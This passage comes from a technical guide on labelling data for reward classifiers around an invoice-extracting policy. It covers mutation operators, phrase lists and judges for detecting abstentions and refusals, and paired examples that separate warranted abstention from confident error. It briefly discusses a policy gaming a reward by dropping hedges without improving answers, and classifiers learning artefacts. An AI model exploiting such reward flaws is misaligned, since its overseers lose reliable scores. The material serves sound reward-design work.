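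That second case is a problem when the earlier response satisfies the constraint by chance. A score of 0.9 is then correct, but the large loss trains the classifier to lower it. In one of the group's sample prompts, for example, the task is to name the main emotion in a sentence, and one constraint limits the reply to 25 words. A short reply would meet that limit even if the model had never seen it. If a fifth of the earlier responses already comply, a fifth of the negative labels are wrong, and so are at least a tenth of the labels in the whole data set.

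In one of two checks on their labels, Ren and colleagues had three computer science students rank the responses in 50 groups of five by how well they satisfied all five constraints. Kendall's tau between the students' rankings and the order in which the constraints were added was 94 on a scale from −100 to 100, which means about 97% of the pairs of responses were in the same order.

This result doesn't rule out wrong labels, because an earlier response may satisfy the next constraint by chance. The two responses may then satisfy equally many constraints, and the instructions told the students to break near-ties in favour of the response that satisfied the constraints more clearly and completely. That would often be the later one, so the ranking would match even though the earlier response's label of 0 was wrong. Ren and colleagues first assumed that the earlier response does not satisfy the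 new constraint, but in the later paper the group claims only that the later response adheres to it more strongly. This weaker claim justifies an order between the two responses, but the labels are still 1 and 0.

In a second, more direct check, the group labelled the training data by hand, trained another classifier on it, and compared the two classifiers on a held-out tenth of the data. The classifier trained on hand labels got 86.1% right, and the one trained on pseudo-labels got 85.3%. With about 14,000 examples in total, the difference is roughly 11 test examples, too few to show that hand labels were better. The result is good evidence that the pseudo-labels did little harm on these constraints, although both classifiers were wrong about one time in seven.

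The group used pseudo-labels only for soft constraints and used rules for hard constraints. But dropping a constraint from the prompt is also a good way to generate format errors. For the invoice reader, an engineer could remove the sentence about three-letter currency codes. Some outputs would then contain "€" or "Euro", which are realistic failures. Many others would still contain "EUR", and a pseudo-label would wrongly mark them as failures. When the requirement is in the schema, the validator catches all of these labeling errors, so there is no reason to accept the noise.

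### Examples that look wrong but comply

A training set also needs hard positives, which are compliant examples that look unusual and are easy to reject by mistake. Without them, the classifier can learn that anything out of the ordinary is a failure. All of these variations on the good output satisfy the invoice schema:

- The keys are in a different order.
- The object is spread over several indented lines, or has no spaces at all.
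- The total is `1240` or `1.24e3`.
- The currency is `"\u0045UR"`, which a JSON parser reads as EUR.
- The invoice number is `"2291"`. This looks like a number that the policy has wrongly put in quotation marks, but the schema requires a string.
- The due date is `null`.

For abstention, it matters most that the positives include enough `null` values. If `null` is rare among them, the classifier may learn to reject it, and the policy will then learn to write a date even when there is none. Rejecting unusual spacing does less damage because it only makes the policy's outputs more uniform.

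Operators that are supposed to be harmless need checking too. For example, rewriting `1240` as `01240` or `1240.` makes the JSON invalid. After running the validator, the engineer should parse the new output and compare it with the seed to make sure the data hasn't changed. Under Zhong and colleagues' rules, two objects are equivalent if they have the same keys with equivalent values. Their rules also require lists to have equivalent elements in the same order, strings to be identical, and numbers to agree in value and type.

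The rule for numbers is too strict for invoices, because some parsers read `1240` as an integer and `1240.00` as a decimal. Comparing the numeric values is enough. The rule for lists is right, since an operator that shuffles line items might change the document's meaning.

The validator won't catch every rewrite that breaks the prompt's instructions. JSON Schema doesn't regulate the order of keys, so if the prompt asks for the invoice number first, an output that puts it later still passes. The engineer has to leave out the operator that reorders keys or write a separate check for key order.

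Hard positives also help to balance the labels. Applying ten damaging operators to every seed would give ten failures for each pass, and a classifier trained on that data could do well by rejecting nearly everything. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite imbalance in models that score each step of a mathematical solution. In a widely used training set, people had marked 73.1% of the steps as correct. On a benchmark, one leading model passed 95.4% of the correct steps but also 69.3% of the wrong ones. The imbalance is probably only part of the reason the model passed so many wrong steps, but it is easy to avoid when the engineer controls how many examples of each kind to generate.

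### Edits that need a language model

A program can delete a key, but researchers need a language model for edits such as making an explanation slightly less accurate. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used one to make such edits for Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. A trajectory is the full record of a model's work on a task, including its messages and its calls to tools such as a search engine. In each pair, one trajectory is better, and the reward model or judge must identify it.

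To make a near-miss, Wang and colleagues started from a trajectory with a top score and had a language model introduce one fault, such as still following a requirement that the user had since changed. The model could alter only the text that the user sees, not the tool calls or their results, and had to keep the style similar. They discarded an edit if it changed the user's request, unintentionally contradicted the tool results, or altered the length or formatting so much that the original and the edit became trivial to tell apart.

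They also based the labels on model judgments rather than on the intended fault. A panel of language models scored every trajectory from 1 to 5, another check compared the two trajectories in each pair directly, and only pairs with a consistent result were kept. Two people then independently judged 291 of the pairs. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.71 to 0.86 depending on the type of task.

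The resulting pairs are difficult, and even the best reward model or judge that Wang and colleagues tested chose the better trajectory only 70.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also controlled for length, and in six of the seven task groups the better and worse trajectories had almost the same average length. The exception was safety refusals, where the worse trajectories averaged 2,233 tokens and the better ones 1,219, so a judge might have gotten many of those 51 pairs right just by preferring the shorter trajectory.

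In *StructReward*, Li, Sun and Zhao (2026) trained models to solve problems with images. To make near-miss examples, they had a strong language model rewrite exactly one step of a solution that had reached the right answer. A program kept the rewrite only if exactly one step had changed materially and the whole response still parsed. The model in training had to say whether a solution contained an error, find it, and pick the correct version out of two.

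Removing these examples lowered a four-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 64.4 to 63.0, with drops of 0.8 to 2.3 points on each. But these are single training runs, and Li and colleagues warn against reading much into small gaps. They also used the examples to train the policy instead of a reward model, so the result only indirectly supports using such edits to train a classifier.

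The program's checks also confirm only that one step changed, not that the new step is wrong. A language model asked to spoil "12 ÷ 4 = 3" might write "a quarter of 12 is 3", which is still correct. For the invoice reader, the validator can confirm that an edit broke the format, but for errors of meaning the engineer needs a second judgment on each edit, as Wang and colleagues had.

### When the classifier learns the edits instead of the errors

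The main objection to synthetic near-misses is that they carry traces of the program that made them. Suppose a Python program parses a valid output, deletes a key, and writes the result back as text. Python's standard JSON library turns `1240.00` into `1240.0`, so every mutated output has one decimal place in its total, while the untouched outputs have two. A classifier can then separate them perfectly by counting decimals, without learning to detect missing keys.

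The program that corrupts the valid outputs can easily leave other traces by accident. The extra key might always be `foo`, the misspelling might always be a missing letter, or the added prose might always be "Here is the invoice:". A classifier that learns these patterns would do very well on test data from the same program and badly on the policy's real mistakes.

Agrawal and colleagues warn that synthetic changes to mathematical solutions can introduce superficial features for a model to exploit. They also reject using steps from unrelated problems, which are too easy to spot, and wrong steps written by a language model, which need additional filtering or human checks. Their method, PRISM, takes a later step from the same solution and presents it as the next one. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, the final root might appear before the simplifications that lead to it.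 The step is real text and may be true, but it comes too early. PRISM expanded about 26,000 training pairs to about 220,000 without new labelling.

Their experiments don't compare PRISM's negatives with synthetic ones, so they don't test the warning, but they do show that better negatives aren't enough. The table gives the error rates of the same seven-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training. A pairwise loss trains the model on the difference between its scores for a right and a wrong step, while a pointwise loss, such as the binary cross-entropy above, treats each step separately.

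| Training | Wrong steps passed | Correct steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| pairwise loss, without the later-step negatives | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| pointwise loss, with them | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| full PRISM: pairwise loss, later-step negatives, easier pairs first | 47.1% | 12.7% |

With a pointwise loss, the extra negatives barely helped. The full method passed far fewer wrong steps, but it rejected about three times as many correct ones as the original model. PRISM's labels also assume that skipping a simplification and writing the root directly is a mistake, which isn't necessarily true.

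For the invoice reader, the most effective precaution is to send both classes through the same program. The engineer makes one damaging edit and one harmless edit to each seed, such as deleting `currency` and moving `currency` to the end, and writes both results with the same library. Both totals now read `1240.0`, so the decimals no longer predict the label. Editing the text without parsing it first also avoids the problem with decimals, and it is the only way to produce errors like truncation. It also helps to take details from real material, such as extra keys from other companies' invoice schemas and introductory sentences from the outputs of several models.

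Natural failures have no traces of a mutation program. In Plan-RewardBench, 70% of the trajectories came from models attempting the task, 22% from small edits by a language model, and 8% from rules. Wang and colleagues chose this mixture to keep the failures realistic, and used the edits to cover kinds of failure that were otherwise missing. The same mixture seems a sensible aim for invoices, although a strong policy may not fail often enough to supply 70% of the negatives.

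A weaker model fails more often. The small Llama model that Geng and colleagues tested without constraints produced no valid object for about a third of the schemas with 10 to 30 fields. But a weaker model's mistakes may differ from those of the policy, whose outputs the classifier will have to score. Early checkpoints of the policy are a good compromise, since they fail more often than later ones and probably in similar ways. The engineer can also count each type of error in these outputs and apply mutation operators in roughly the same proportions.

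Two tests can show whether the editing program still leaves traces in the outputs. In the first, the engineer leaves some operators out of training and measures how well the classifier detects the errors they produce. A classifier that has learned what the schema requires should also detect unfamiliar kinds of error. The second test uses only compliant outputs, half of them untouched and half with harmless edits. The engineer removes the intended differences, such as key order, then trains a second classifier to tell the two halves apart. If it does better than chance on new examples, the program is still leaving traces, and the engineer should find them before training the real classifier.

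## How can a scorer tell that a response abstains?

If the policy puts its answer in a field such as `due_date`, a parser can detect an abstention by looking for `null`. If the policy replies in sentences, the scorer needs a list of phrases, a trained classifier or an LLM judge. Detecting an abstention does not establish whether it was warranted.

### Replies that are hard to classify

Suppose a bookkeeper asks the invoice reader in plain English when an invoice is due. A simple phrase list counts a reply as an abstention if it contains "I can't", "I'm not sure" or "I don't know". The table shows how it classifies seven deliberately difficult replies.

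| Reply | Phrase list | Sensible label |
|---|---|---|
| "It's due on 12 June 2026, but I can't rule out a misprint." | abstention | answer |
| "I'm not sure how this supplier writes dates, but it's probably 12 June 2026." | abstention | answer |
| "Does this supplier write the day or the month first?" | answer | depends on the setting |
| "It's due in June, but I can't read the day." | abstention | abstention, if the bookkeeper needs the day |
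| "It's due on 12 June 2026. A note on the invoice says 'I don't know who ordered this'." | abstention | answer |
| `"due_date": null` | answer | abstention, under this instruction |
| "The invoice doesn't mention payment terms." | answer | abstention |

The last column tests only whether the reply gives a due date that the bookkeeper could enter. A hedged date still counts as an answer, wherever the hedge comes in the sentence, because if the date is wrong, the bookkeeper will pay on the wrong day. An engineer who wants to reward expressions of doubt can ask for a separate statement of confidence, as An and Xu did.

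The question about day and month gives no date, so it's an abstention if the exchange ends there. If the bookkeeper can reply, it may need its own label. "In June" is enough for someone planning monthly spending but not for someone scheduling a payment. The engineer should write down how to label such cases before anyone labels data, because otherwise each annotator will label them differently.

### Tests on safety refusals

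*A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared all three kinds of detector on 200 responses from 32 models to requests for toxic proteins. Two annotators labelled each response as refusal or compliance, agreeing on 90.5% and settling the rest by discussion. The phrase list had 31 entries, such as "I'm sorry" and "As an AI". The classifier, from the safety-refusal benchmark SORRY-Bench, was a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model fine-tuned on human judgements. The LLM judge was GPT-4o, with no examples in its prompt.

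| Detector | Accuracy | Refusals found, out of 94 | Compliant responses wrongly flagged, out of 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| phrase list | 77.5% | 53 | 4 |
| SORRY-Bench classifier | 90.0% | 87 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 84 | 2 |

The phrase list was usually right when it flagged a response, but its recall was only 56.4%. Most of the refusals it missed were worded indirectly. The classifier's recall was 92.6%, but it raised the most false alarms. The difference of three refusals between the classifier and GPT-4o is too small to mean much, but the phrase list was clearly worse than both. If a detector missed that many abstentions during training with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the scorer would treat the missed ones as wrong answers and give them −1 instead of 0.

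Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found a smaller gap. Three of them labelled a model's responses to the 450 prompts in XSTest, a benchmark that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that sound similar. On the 401 responses where all three agreed, string matching gave the same label 90.0% of the time, and WildGuard, an open moderation model that can detect refusals, did so 96.3% of the time.

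Those figures leave out the hardest responses. On the full set, WildGuard matched the majority label only 89.5% of the time, which implies that it matched on about a third of the disputed responses. Among the disputed responses it labelled as refusals, one asked what food the user's friend liked before recommending a restaurant, and another said it couldn't give specific advice on bed bugs and then offered general information.

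Joad and colleagues attribute the disagreements to ambiguous responses, not to systematic errors by the classifier. But random guessing would have matched the majority about half the time, so WildGuard probably applies a broader definition of refusal than most of the annotators did, and an engineer who uses a ready-made classifier also accepts its definition.

LLM judges have trouble with similar cases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) compares a judge's labels with human labels on 77 responses that didn't comply with a request. The labels agreed 98.7% of the time on whether the response explicitly declined, but only 83.1% of the time on whether it carried out an alternative task.

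The SORRY-Bench model is larger than a small classifier as defined here. In *Measuring What Matters*, Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) list two much smaller open refusal classifiers, built on LongFormer and DistilRoBERTa. They warn that such models, because they learn from generic data, may miss the way a particular application declines, so an engineer may need to fine-tune one. LLM judges worked best in their tests of two chatbots, but the paper gives no accuracy figures.

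### When a phrase list is enough

Phrase lists do much better when something limits how a model can word its abstentions. In *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2024) made models abstain from harmless topics, such as rivers, by prompting them, fine-tuning them or altering their internal activations. They tested detectors on 934 hand-labelled responses, half of them abstentions. A phrase list was 92.3% accurate, compared with 93.6% for GPT-4o without examples and 93.5% for GPT-4o with examples and step-by-step reasoning.

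The phrase list missed 11 of the 467 abstentions and wrongly flagged 61 of the 467 other responses. Many of these 61 began by declining and then gave the information anyway, so Vasisht and colleagues added a second rule for responses in which the list finds a phrase. It changes the label to compliance if the rest of the response is longer than 100 words and contains a word like "however" or "but", followed by something like "here" or "can" instead of "not".

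This reduced the false positives to 41 and raised the missed abstentions to 17, for an accuracy of 93.8%. The rule wouldn't help with the bookkeeper's question, because a reply of "I'm not sure" followed by a date is much shorter than 100 words.

The result most likely differs from the 77.5% that Quan and colleagues measured because Vasisht and colleagues had more control over the models' wording. Quan and colleagues applied one general list to 32 models, each free to decline in its own way. Vasisht and colleagues tested six models, told some of them which word to use, and fine-tuned others on sample abstentions. Their list also included phrases suited to the task, such as "programmed to abstain".

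*OR-Bench* (2024) also supports this explanation. It describes a separate phrase list for each model, drawn up after running that model on 10,000 prompts. GPT-3.5 often began with "I'm sorry, but", while Claude typically began with "I apologize". Results from the lists differed from GPT-4's by only 2.4% for GPT-3.5 and 1.2% for a Llama model. However, these studies used different prompts as well as different lists, so they don't isolate the effect of wording.

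The subject of a question can also limit how a model words an abstention. In *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, Du and Hu (2026) asked models questions with no valid answer, such as dividing by zero, and questions about passages that didn't contain the answer. Their keyword list included "cannot", "undefined" and "no solution". In an audit of 4,500 outputs, the list flagged 751, of which four were false positives. A model has few natural ways to say that a calculation is impossible, and "undefined" rarely appears in an ordinary numerical answer.

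This audit is weaker evidence for phrase lists than it seems. A language model helped to label the outputs, and Du reviewed only the uncertain cases. The audit also didn't count abstentions that the list missed, so it measured precision but not recall. The list that Quan and colleagues tested had a precision of 93.0% but missed 41 of 94 refusals. Du and Hu later replaced their keyword detector with labels that a language model helped to assign.

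The position of a phrase also matters. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports a hand check of 67 responses flagged by a filter, 63 of which were refusals. All 54 responses that opened with a phrase from the filter's list were refusals, and in all four false positives the phrase was in the middle of a substantive answer. Requiring the phrase to come first would have removed those four errors but missed nine real refusals. In the bookkeeper's case, this rule would correct the label on the reply with the quoted note, but not on the one that begins "I'm not sure".

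Phrase lists that accept a match anywhere in a response can flag too many responses as refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested patterns such as "I'm unable to" on 200 responses. The patterns agreed with the majority label from three annotators on 80.0% of them, but flagged more refusals than the annotators did. Quan and colleagues' list had similar accuracy but mostly made the opposite error, missing responses it should have flagged, so an engineer needs to measure both kinds of error on the policy's own outputs.

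### Detecting "I don't know"

Quan's and Joad's results concern safety refusals, and a model that lacks information may use none of the same phrases. In one test, Du and Hu looked at 50 impossible maths or code questions for each model and subject, and found essentially no standard refusals. Responses that identified the problem used other wording. A list of phrases designed for safety refusals would therefore miss nearly all of these abstentions.

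*Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) tests an abstention detector that combines a keyword search with an LLM judge. The detector agreed with the human majority on 84 of 100 responses. It found 30 of the 33 abstentions (90.9% recall) but also flagged 13 responses that weren't abstentions (69.8% precision).

Most of those 13 errors came from the judge giving too much weight to hedges. Some responses contained long arguments that the information was insufficient but still ended with a definite boxed answer. Two of the three missed abstentions contained a number or an option letter that the detector wrongly counted as an answer.

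These results look worse than GPT-4o's on safety refusals, but the detector and the responses were different, so they don't show that abstention is harder to detect than refusal. The results are still useful for identifying which examples a detector needs. If the policy marks its final answer with a box or a tag, a program should read that first and treat any definite value inside it as an answer, regardless of the reasoning.

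A judge used to detect abstention should read the whole response. *VISTA* (2025) describes a method that splits a response into separate claims before judging them. The method missed some abstentions because a sentence that declines to answer contains little to extract as a claim, so the abstention was dropped before judging.

### Declaring an abstention

An engineer can avoid most of these problems by training the policy to mark abstentions in a form a parser can read, as the invoice reader does with `null`. Another option is a separate field, such as `due_date_status`, that permits only "stated" and "not stated". For prose responses, the instruction can require the policy to abstain with a fixed word and nothing else.

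A scorer can then detect abstention by looking up a value or counting. *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD* (2026) tests a system that finds clauses in contracts and abstains by returning no text. The system returned text for 1,335 of the 2,938 questions that had no annotated answer, or 45.4%. Counting these responses didn't require interpreting their wording. The system often failed to abstain even though it had an easy way to declare an abstention.

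Policies don't always use the declared form. Vasisht and colleagues told models to reply with only the word "Abstained" when a question touched a forbidden topic. Llama 3.1 used the word exactly as instructed 93% of the time, and Gemma 2 did so 82%. An exact-match parser would miss the other abstentions.

A format gate or constrained decoding can enforce the declared form. The declared value must also never be a valid answer, so `null` is safer than the string `"NONE"`, which could be a supplier's reference code.

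A parser that reads only the declared field can still miss a contradiction elsewhere in the output. Suppose another version of the invoice schema allows notes:

```
{"due_date": null,
 "notes": "Payment is probably due on 12 June 2026."}
```

If a response abstains in the date field but gives a date in the notes, the parser records an abstention, while a bookkeeper who reads the notes gets a date. If that date is wrong, the policy has given a wrong answer without being penalized for it. Some of the models that Vasisht and colleagues tested did the same in prose, writing "Abstained" and then providing the information. A response can also put a date in the field and say in the notes that the invoice doesn't give one. The parser then records an answer, which is right if the accounting software will use the date, but a person would want to know that it was a guess.

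The simplest solution is to forbid free text, as the original invoice schema does. If users need notes, the scorer can still treat the field as the official declaration and check the notes for a due date whenever the field is `null`. This is narrower than detecting abstention in open prose, though the check still has to distinguish a due date from an invoice date. The check shouldn't cover reasoning that users never see, because that reasoning may include a date that the policy correctly leaves out of its answer.

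### What the training set needs

If the policy has to answer in prose, a classifier needs examples in which the same wording appears with different labels. Otherwise, it can learn to identify abstention by matching phrases alone.

A scorer also needs to distinguish abstentions from safety refusals. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) uses sets of four prompts with similar topics and wording. One prompt asks about something fictional, so the model should lack the knowledge to answer. Another asks about something sensitive, so the model should refuse. Each has a matching control prompt that the model should answer. Of 269 sets, 213 produced the expected behaviour in all six models tested. Responses to such prompts would make good training examples because a scorer couldn't infer the label from the topic alone.

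For the bookkeeper's question, the training set should include:

- direct abstentions in varied wording, including some without a stock phrase, such as "The invoice doesn't mention payment terms"
- abstentions that mention other dates or numbers, such as the invoice date or the total
- plain answers, including very short ones
- answers with a hedge before or after the date
- replies that begin by declining and then give a date
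- answers that quote someone else saying "I don't know"
- partial answers and requests for clarification, with labels that follow the written rules
- safety refusals with their own label, matched with abstentions on similar topics
- `null` or the fixed word, both alone and with text that agrees with it or contradicts it
- outputs from several checkpoints of the policy, since its way of abstaining may change during training

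## What examples separate warranted abstention from confident error?

A detector can establish that the invoice reader returned `null`, but not whether it should have. That depends on the invoice:

| | Output gives a date | Output is `null` |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice states a due date | correct extraction, or a misreading | unwarranted abstention |
| Invoice states no due date | invented date | warranted abstention |

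All of these outputs can satisfy the schema, so a validator can't label them. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two of these errors when scoring extraction from PDFs, the omission of a value that the document contains and the hallucination of one that it doesn't. The invoice schema requires every field, so an omission appears as `null`. Ferguson and colleagues note that the two errors carry different risks, because a hallucination can pass false information to other systems.

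Their labels came from people who read the documents. It took 67.9 hours to annotate 12,867 values, or about 19 seconds each.

An abstention can be warranted because the input lacks the information needed to answer or because the policy lacks the knowledge. Missing information is the same for every policy, but missing knowledge depends on the policy and its stage of training, so labeling the second case requires a different kind of evidence.

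### Removing or adding the evidence

Once someone has labelled an invoice that has a due date, an engineer can delete that line to make a version without one, which takes almost no extra work. Inserting a due date into an invoice that lacks one does the reverse. The engineer then pairs each version with both outputs, the date and `null`. Each output is correct for one version and wrong for the other, so a classifier has to use the invoice text to judge all four pairs correctly.

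The deletion has to remove all the evidence. Suppose an invoice dated 13 May has the line "Due 12/06/2026" at the top and "30 days net" at the bottom. If only the top line is deleted, a bookkeeper can still work out that payment is due on 12 June. A separate benchmark, also called *ExtractBench* (2026), has models use null for fields "not present in the document", which leaves it unclear whether a date that must be calculated counts as present. The labelling rules should settle this before anyone edits an invoice.

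The edits can also leave traces. If every invoice without a due date has a gap where the date used to be, the classifier can learn to look for the gap. Deleting an unrelated line from the invoices that keep their due dates removes this clue, because those invoices then have gaps too.

Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, used paired answerable and unanswerable problems to train a policy of three billion parameters. The training data came from a set of 50,000 paired maths problems, and about 30% of the problems they sampled were unanswerable. One of their examples gives an equation for *x* and asks for *x*² + *y*, but never defines *y*. The policy should reply "I don't know" and explain what is missing. The reward has four parts:

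- **Format:** 1 if the output has the required tags and puts its final reply in a box, otherwise 0.
- **Answer, for answerable problems:** 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".
- **Abstention, for unanswerable problems:** 0.3 for "I don't know".
- **Explanation, after a correct abstention:** another 0.7 if a verifier decides that the policy has identified what is missing.

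The verifier is a small classifier with three billion parameters. It compares the policy's explanation with a reference explanation, so it doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

This reward trains the policy to detect missing information, but not to abstain when it can't solve an answerable problem. In that case, a wrong guess earns 0 and "I don't know" earns −1, so the reward favors guessing.

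Liang and colleagues tested several versions on about 2,900 questions from a range of subjects:

| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| without unanswerable problems | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| without the −1 penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% |
| full reward | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

The unanswerable problems were essential for teaching abstention. Liang and colleagues conclude that their method preserves performance on answerable questions. This is true compared with the original model, but the abstentions did reduce accuracy, which was ten points higher when the unanswerable problems were left out. The data also need examples of unwarranted abstention, marked as mistakes. Without the penalty for these, the policy declined more than a third of the questions it could have answered.

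### Estimating what the policy knows

Some invoices contain the information in a form that the policy can't reliably use. For example, an invoice dated 13 May with the French payment terms "30 jours fin de mois" (30 days, then the end of the month) is due on 30 June. One policy may calculate this date correctly every time, while another rarely does, so `null` might be a sensible output only for the second policy.

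*R-Tuning* (2023) introduced a method that divides training questions by whether the model can answer them, then trains the model to decline the ones it can't. According to Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, the method queries the model once per question. They instead sample ten answers to each open-ended question and use the share that is correct.

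Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, use such an estimate to set the reward for abstaining. They train search agents, which are models that look up information before answering. For each question, they estimate the probability *p* that a version of the agent trained without abstention will answer correctly. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns

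abstention reward = 1 − *p*^γ

The exponent γ, called the courage factor, is between 0 and 1, and lower values make abstaining less attractive. The reward also changes if the agent abstains more or less often than expected across a batch.

Suppose an engineer samples 16 answers to the invoice with French terms and three are right. The estimate is *p* = 3/16 ≈ 0.19. Abstaining earns a reward of 1 − *p*^γ, which is 0.81 with γ = 1 and 0.28 with γ = 0.2, the value that worked best in the study.

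Abstaining is better here, because a right answer earns 1 but comes only 19% of the time, so answering earns 0.19 on average. Zhang and colleagues treat *p*^γ as the expected reward for answering, which would wrongly make answering the better choice. Before the batch adjustment, the two choices have the same expected reward when *p* is about 0.245, so four right answers out of 16 would be just enough to favour answering.

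A sample of 16 answers is too small to settle such a close case. With three right answers, a 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 7% to 43%. The label "usually wrong" is safe, but a label that depends on whether *p* is above or below 0.245 is close to random. Sampling only one answer is worse, because if the true probability is 3/16, it will classify the question as known 19% of the time.

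The engineer should keep the questions that the policy always or never gets right, because they have the clearest labels. Borderline questions need more sampled answers or should be left out. Zhang and colleagues instead removed the easiest and hardest questions when selecting training questions for their agent, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer earns the same reward. A classifier can still use those questions because it learns from each labelled example directly.

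For an agent first fine-tuned on examples of successful searches, setting γ to 0.2 raised the share of attempted answers that were correct from 55.9% to 66.2% on three question-answering benchmarks. The share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 52.9%.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the simpler approach of adding unanswerable questions to the training set. When 30% of the training questions were unanswerable, an agent trained from scratch abstained on 52.2% of the test questions, while one that began with the fine-tuning abstained on only 1.8%. Liang and colleagues used a similar proportion and got much better results. They also penalized unwarranted abstentions and first fine-tuned the policy on examples of abstention. Either could explain the difference, but neither study isolates the cause.

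An and Xu label confidence by comparing a model's answers with one another. They sample ten answers and group those that mean the same thing. The label "sure" earns a reward if the answer's group has at least five members, and "unsure" earns one if the group is smaller. This reward measures consistency, and a model can be consistently wrong, so they added a separate reward for matching the reference answer.

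### Labels that go out of date

A label based on what the policy knows may stop being true as training continues. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on questions it already answered correctly and with high certainty, to avoid teaching it new facts. Its probability for the right answer still rose on 69% of the multiple-choice questions where that probability had started below 0.5. Some of the increases may have been small, so the share of labels that became wrong is probably lower.

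Outdated labels teach a policy to decline questions that it has since learned to answer. Zhu and colleagues report that training on labels from the initial model lowered accuracy on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, from 45.1% to 28.6%. They attribute the drop partly to outdated labels and partly to similar questions with opposite labels. To address this, they first fine-tune a copy of the model, then discard the "I don't know" examples on which the copy improves.

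For a small classifier, the engineer should record which checkpoint produced each label and how many of that checkpoint's answers were right, then repeat the estimate on a sample of questions as the policy changes. The label for an invoice with no due date doesn't need this, because the date is missing however the policy is trained.

Both kinds of label can matter when a model answers from retrieved documents but also remembers facts from training. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training examples with both helpful and unhelpful documents, where the target is a correct answer or a refusal, depending on the model's knowledge state. A new invoice is a simpler case because the policy can't remember a due date it has never seen.

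### Making confidently wrong answers

The most realistic wrong answers come from the policy itself. In the example with French terms, 13 of the 16 samples were wrong, and any of those that state a date without a hedge can be used as examples of confident error. The engineer still needs the right date, and must check that a rejected answer isn't the same date in a different format.

As the policy improves, these errors become rarer, but a program can create more by replacing the correct value with a wrong one. The invoice date or delivery date is a much better replacement than a random date, which the classifier can reject just because it isn't on the invoice. To reject a date that is on the invoice, the classifier has to distinguish between the dates. The program should leave out invoices where payment is due on the invoice date, because the replacement would then be correct.

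The engineer can also remove the hedge from a wrong answer, so that "It's probably due on 6 December" becomes "It's due on 6 December". This changes nothing but the tone, and it is useful only if the engineer also removes hedges from correct answers. If all the confident replies in the training set are wrong, the classifier can learn to penalize confidence instead of errors.

Reward models trained on general preferences often favor confident answers. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports a test in which the same response appeared with different confidence scores. The reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher score, whether the response was originally the better or the worse one in its pair. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models preferred direct answers whether or not they were correct. A small classifier fine-tuned from such a model may inherit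 this preference.

### A balanced set

To prevent either bias, right and wrong answers should be equally likely to have an assured tone. Suppose a supplier in Boston also sends an invoice with the line "Due 12/06/2026". In American order, this means 6 December. The table combines six replies with three invoices:

| Reply to the bookkeeper | Lyon, dated | Boston, dated | Lyon, undated |
|---|---|---|---|
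| "It's due on 12 June 2026." | right | wrong | invented |
| "It's probably due on 12 June 2026." | right | wrong | invented |
| "It's due on 6 December 2026." | wrong | right | invented |
| "It's probably due on 6 December 2026." | wrong | right | invented |
| "The invoice gives no due date." | unwarranted | unwarranted | warranted |
| "Sorry, I couldn't find a due date." | unwarranted | unwarranted | warranted |

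Each reply is acceptable for one invoice, and each invoice has two acceptable replies. A classifier therefore learns nothing about the label from the tone, date or invoice alone. Twelve of the 18 combinations are wrong, so counting each acceptable one twice would balance the labels. The full set should repeat this pattern with many dates, suppliers and ways of abstaining.

Balancing tone in this way can discard useful evidence. If a policy hedges more when it is likely to be wrong, its hedges help identify errors, and a balanced set teaches the classifier to ignore them. *One Bias After Another* says its correction may remove some real information from reward models that aren't strongly biased. Balancing is still the better choice for judging correctness, because in reinforcement learning the policy can drop the word "probably" without improving its answer, and a classifier that gives credit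 for an assured tone would reward that change.

If the engineer also wants to reward honest hedging, the hedge needs its own label, based on how often the policy answers that question correctly. A policy that answers a question correctly in 3 of 16 attempts should hedge in all 16, including the three correct ones. Labelling a hedge as a mistake whenever the answer is correct would penalize the policy for expressing warranted uncertainty.

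*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) similarly trains a policy's confidence separately from its reasoning and answers. The policy learns confidence from all the responses, with low confidence targets for the wrong ones, but it learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones. Discarding the wrong responses would remove the examples where low confidence is appropriate.

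### Separate labels for reading and judgement

An unwarranted abstention can result from a reading error, as when the policy misses the line with the due date and then sensibly returns `null`. A confident error can follow an accurate reading. For example, the policy may read "12/06/2026" on an invoice with no address or other clue to the date order and pick 6 December anyway. A label on the final output marks both as wrong, but it doesn't show whether the mistake was in reading the invoice or in deciding whether to answer.

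*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) trains a reward model to score the three steps of each response separately. The policies answer questions about images, some of which are ambiguous, such as a picture of unmarked capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. The perception step describes the image, the calibration step judges whether that description is enough to act on, and the last step is the reply to the user.

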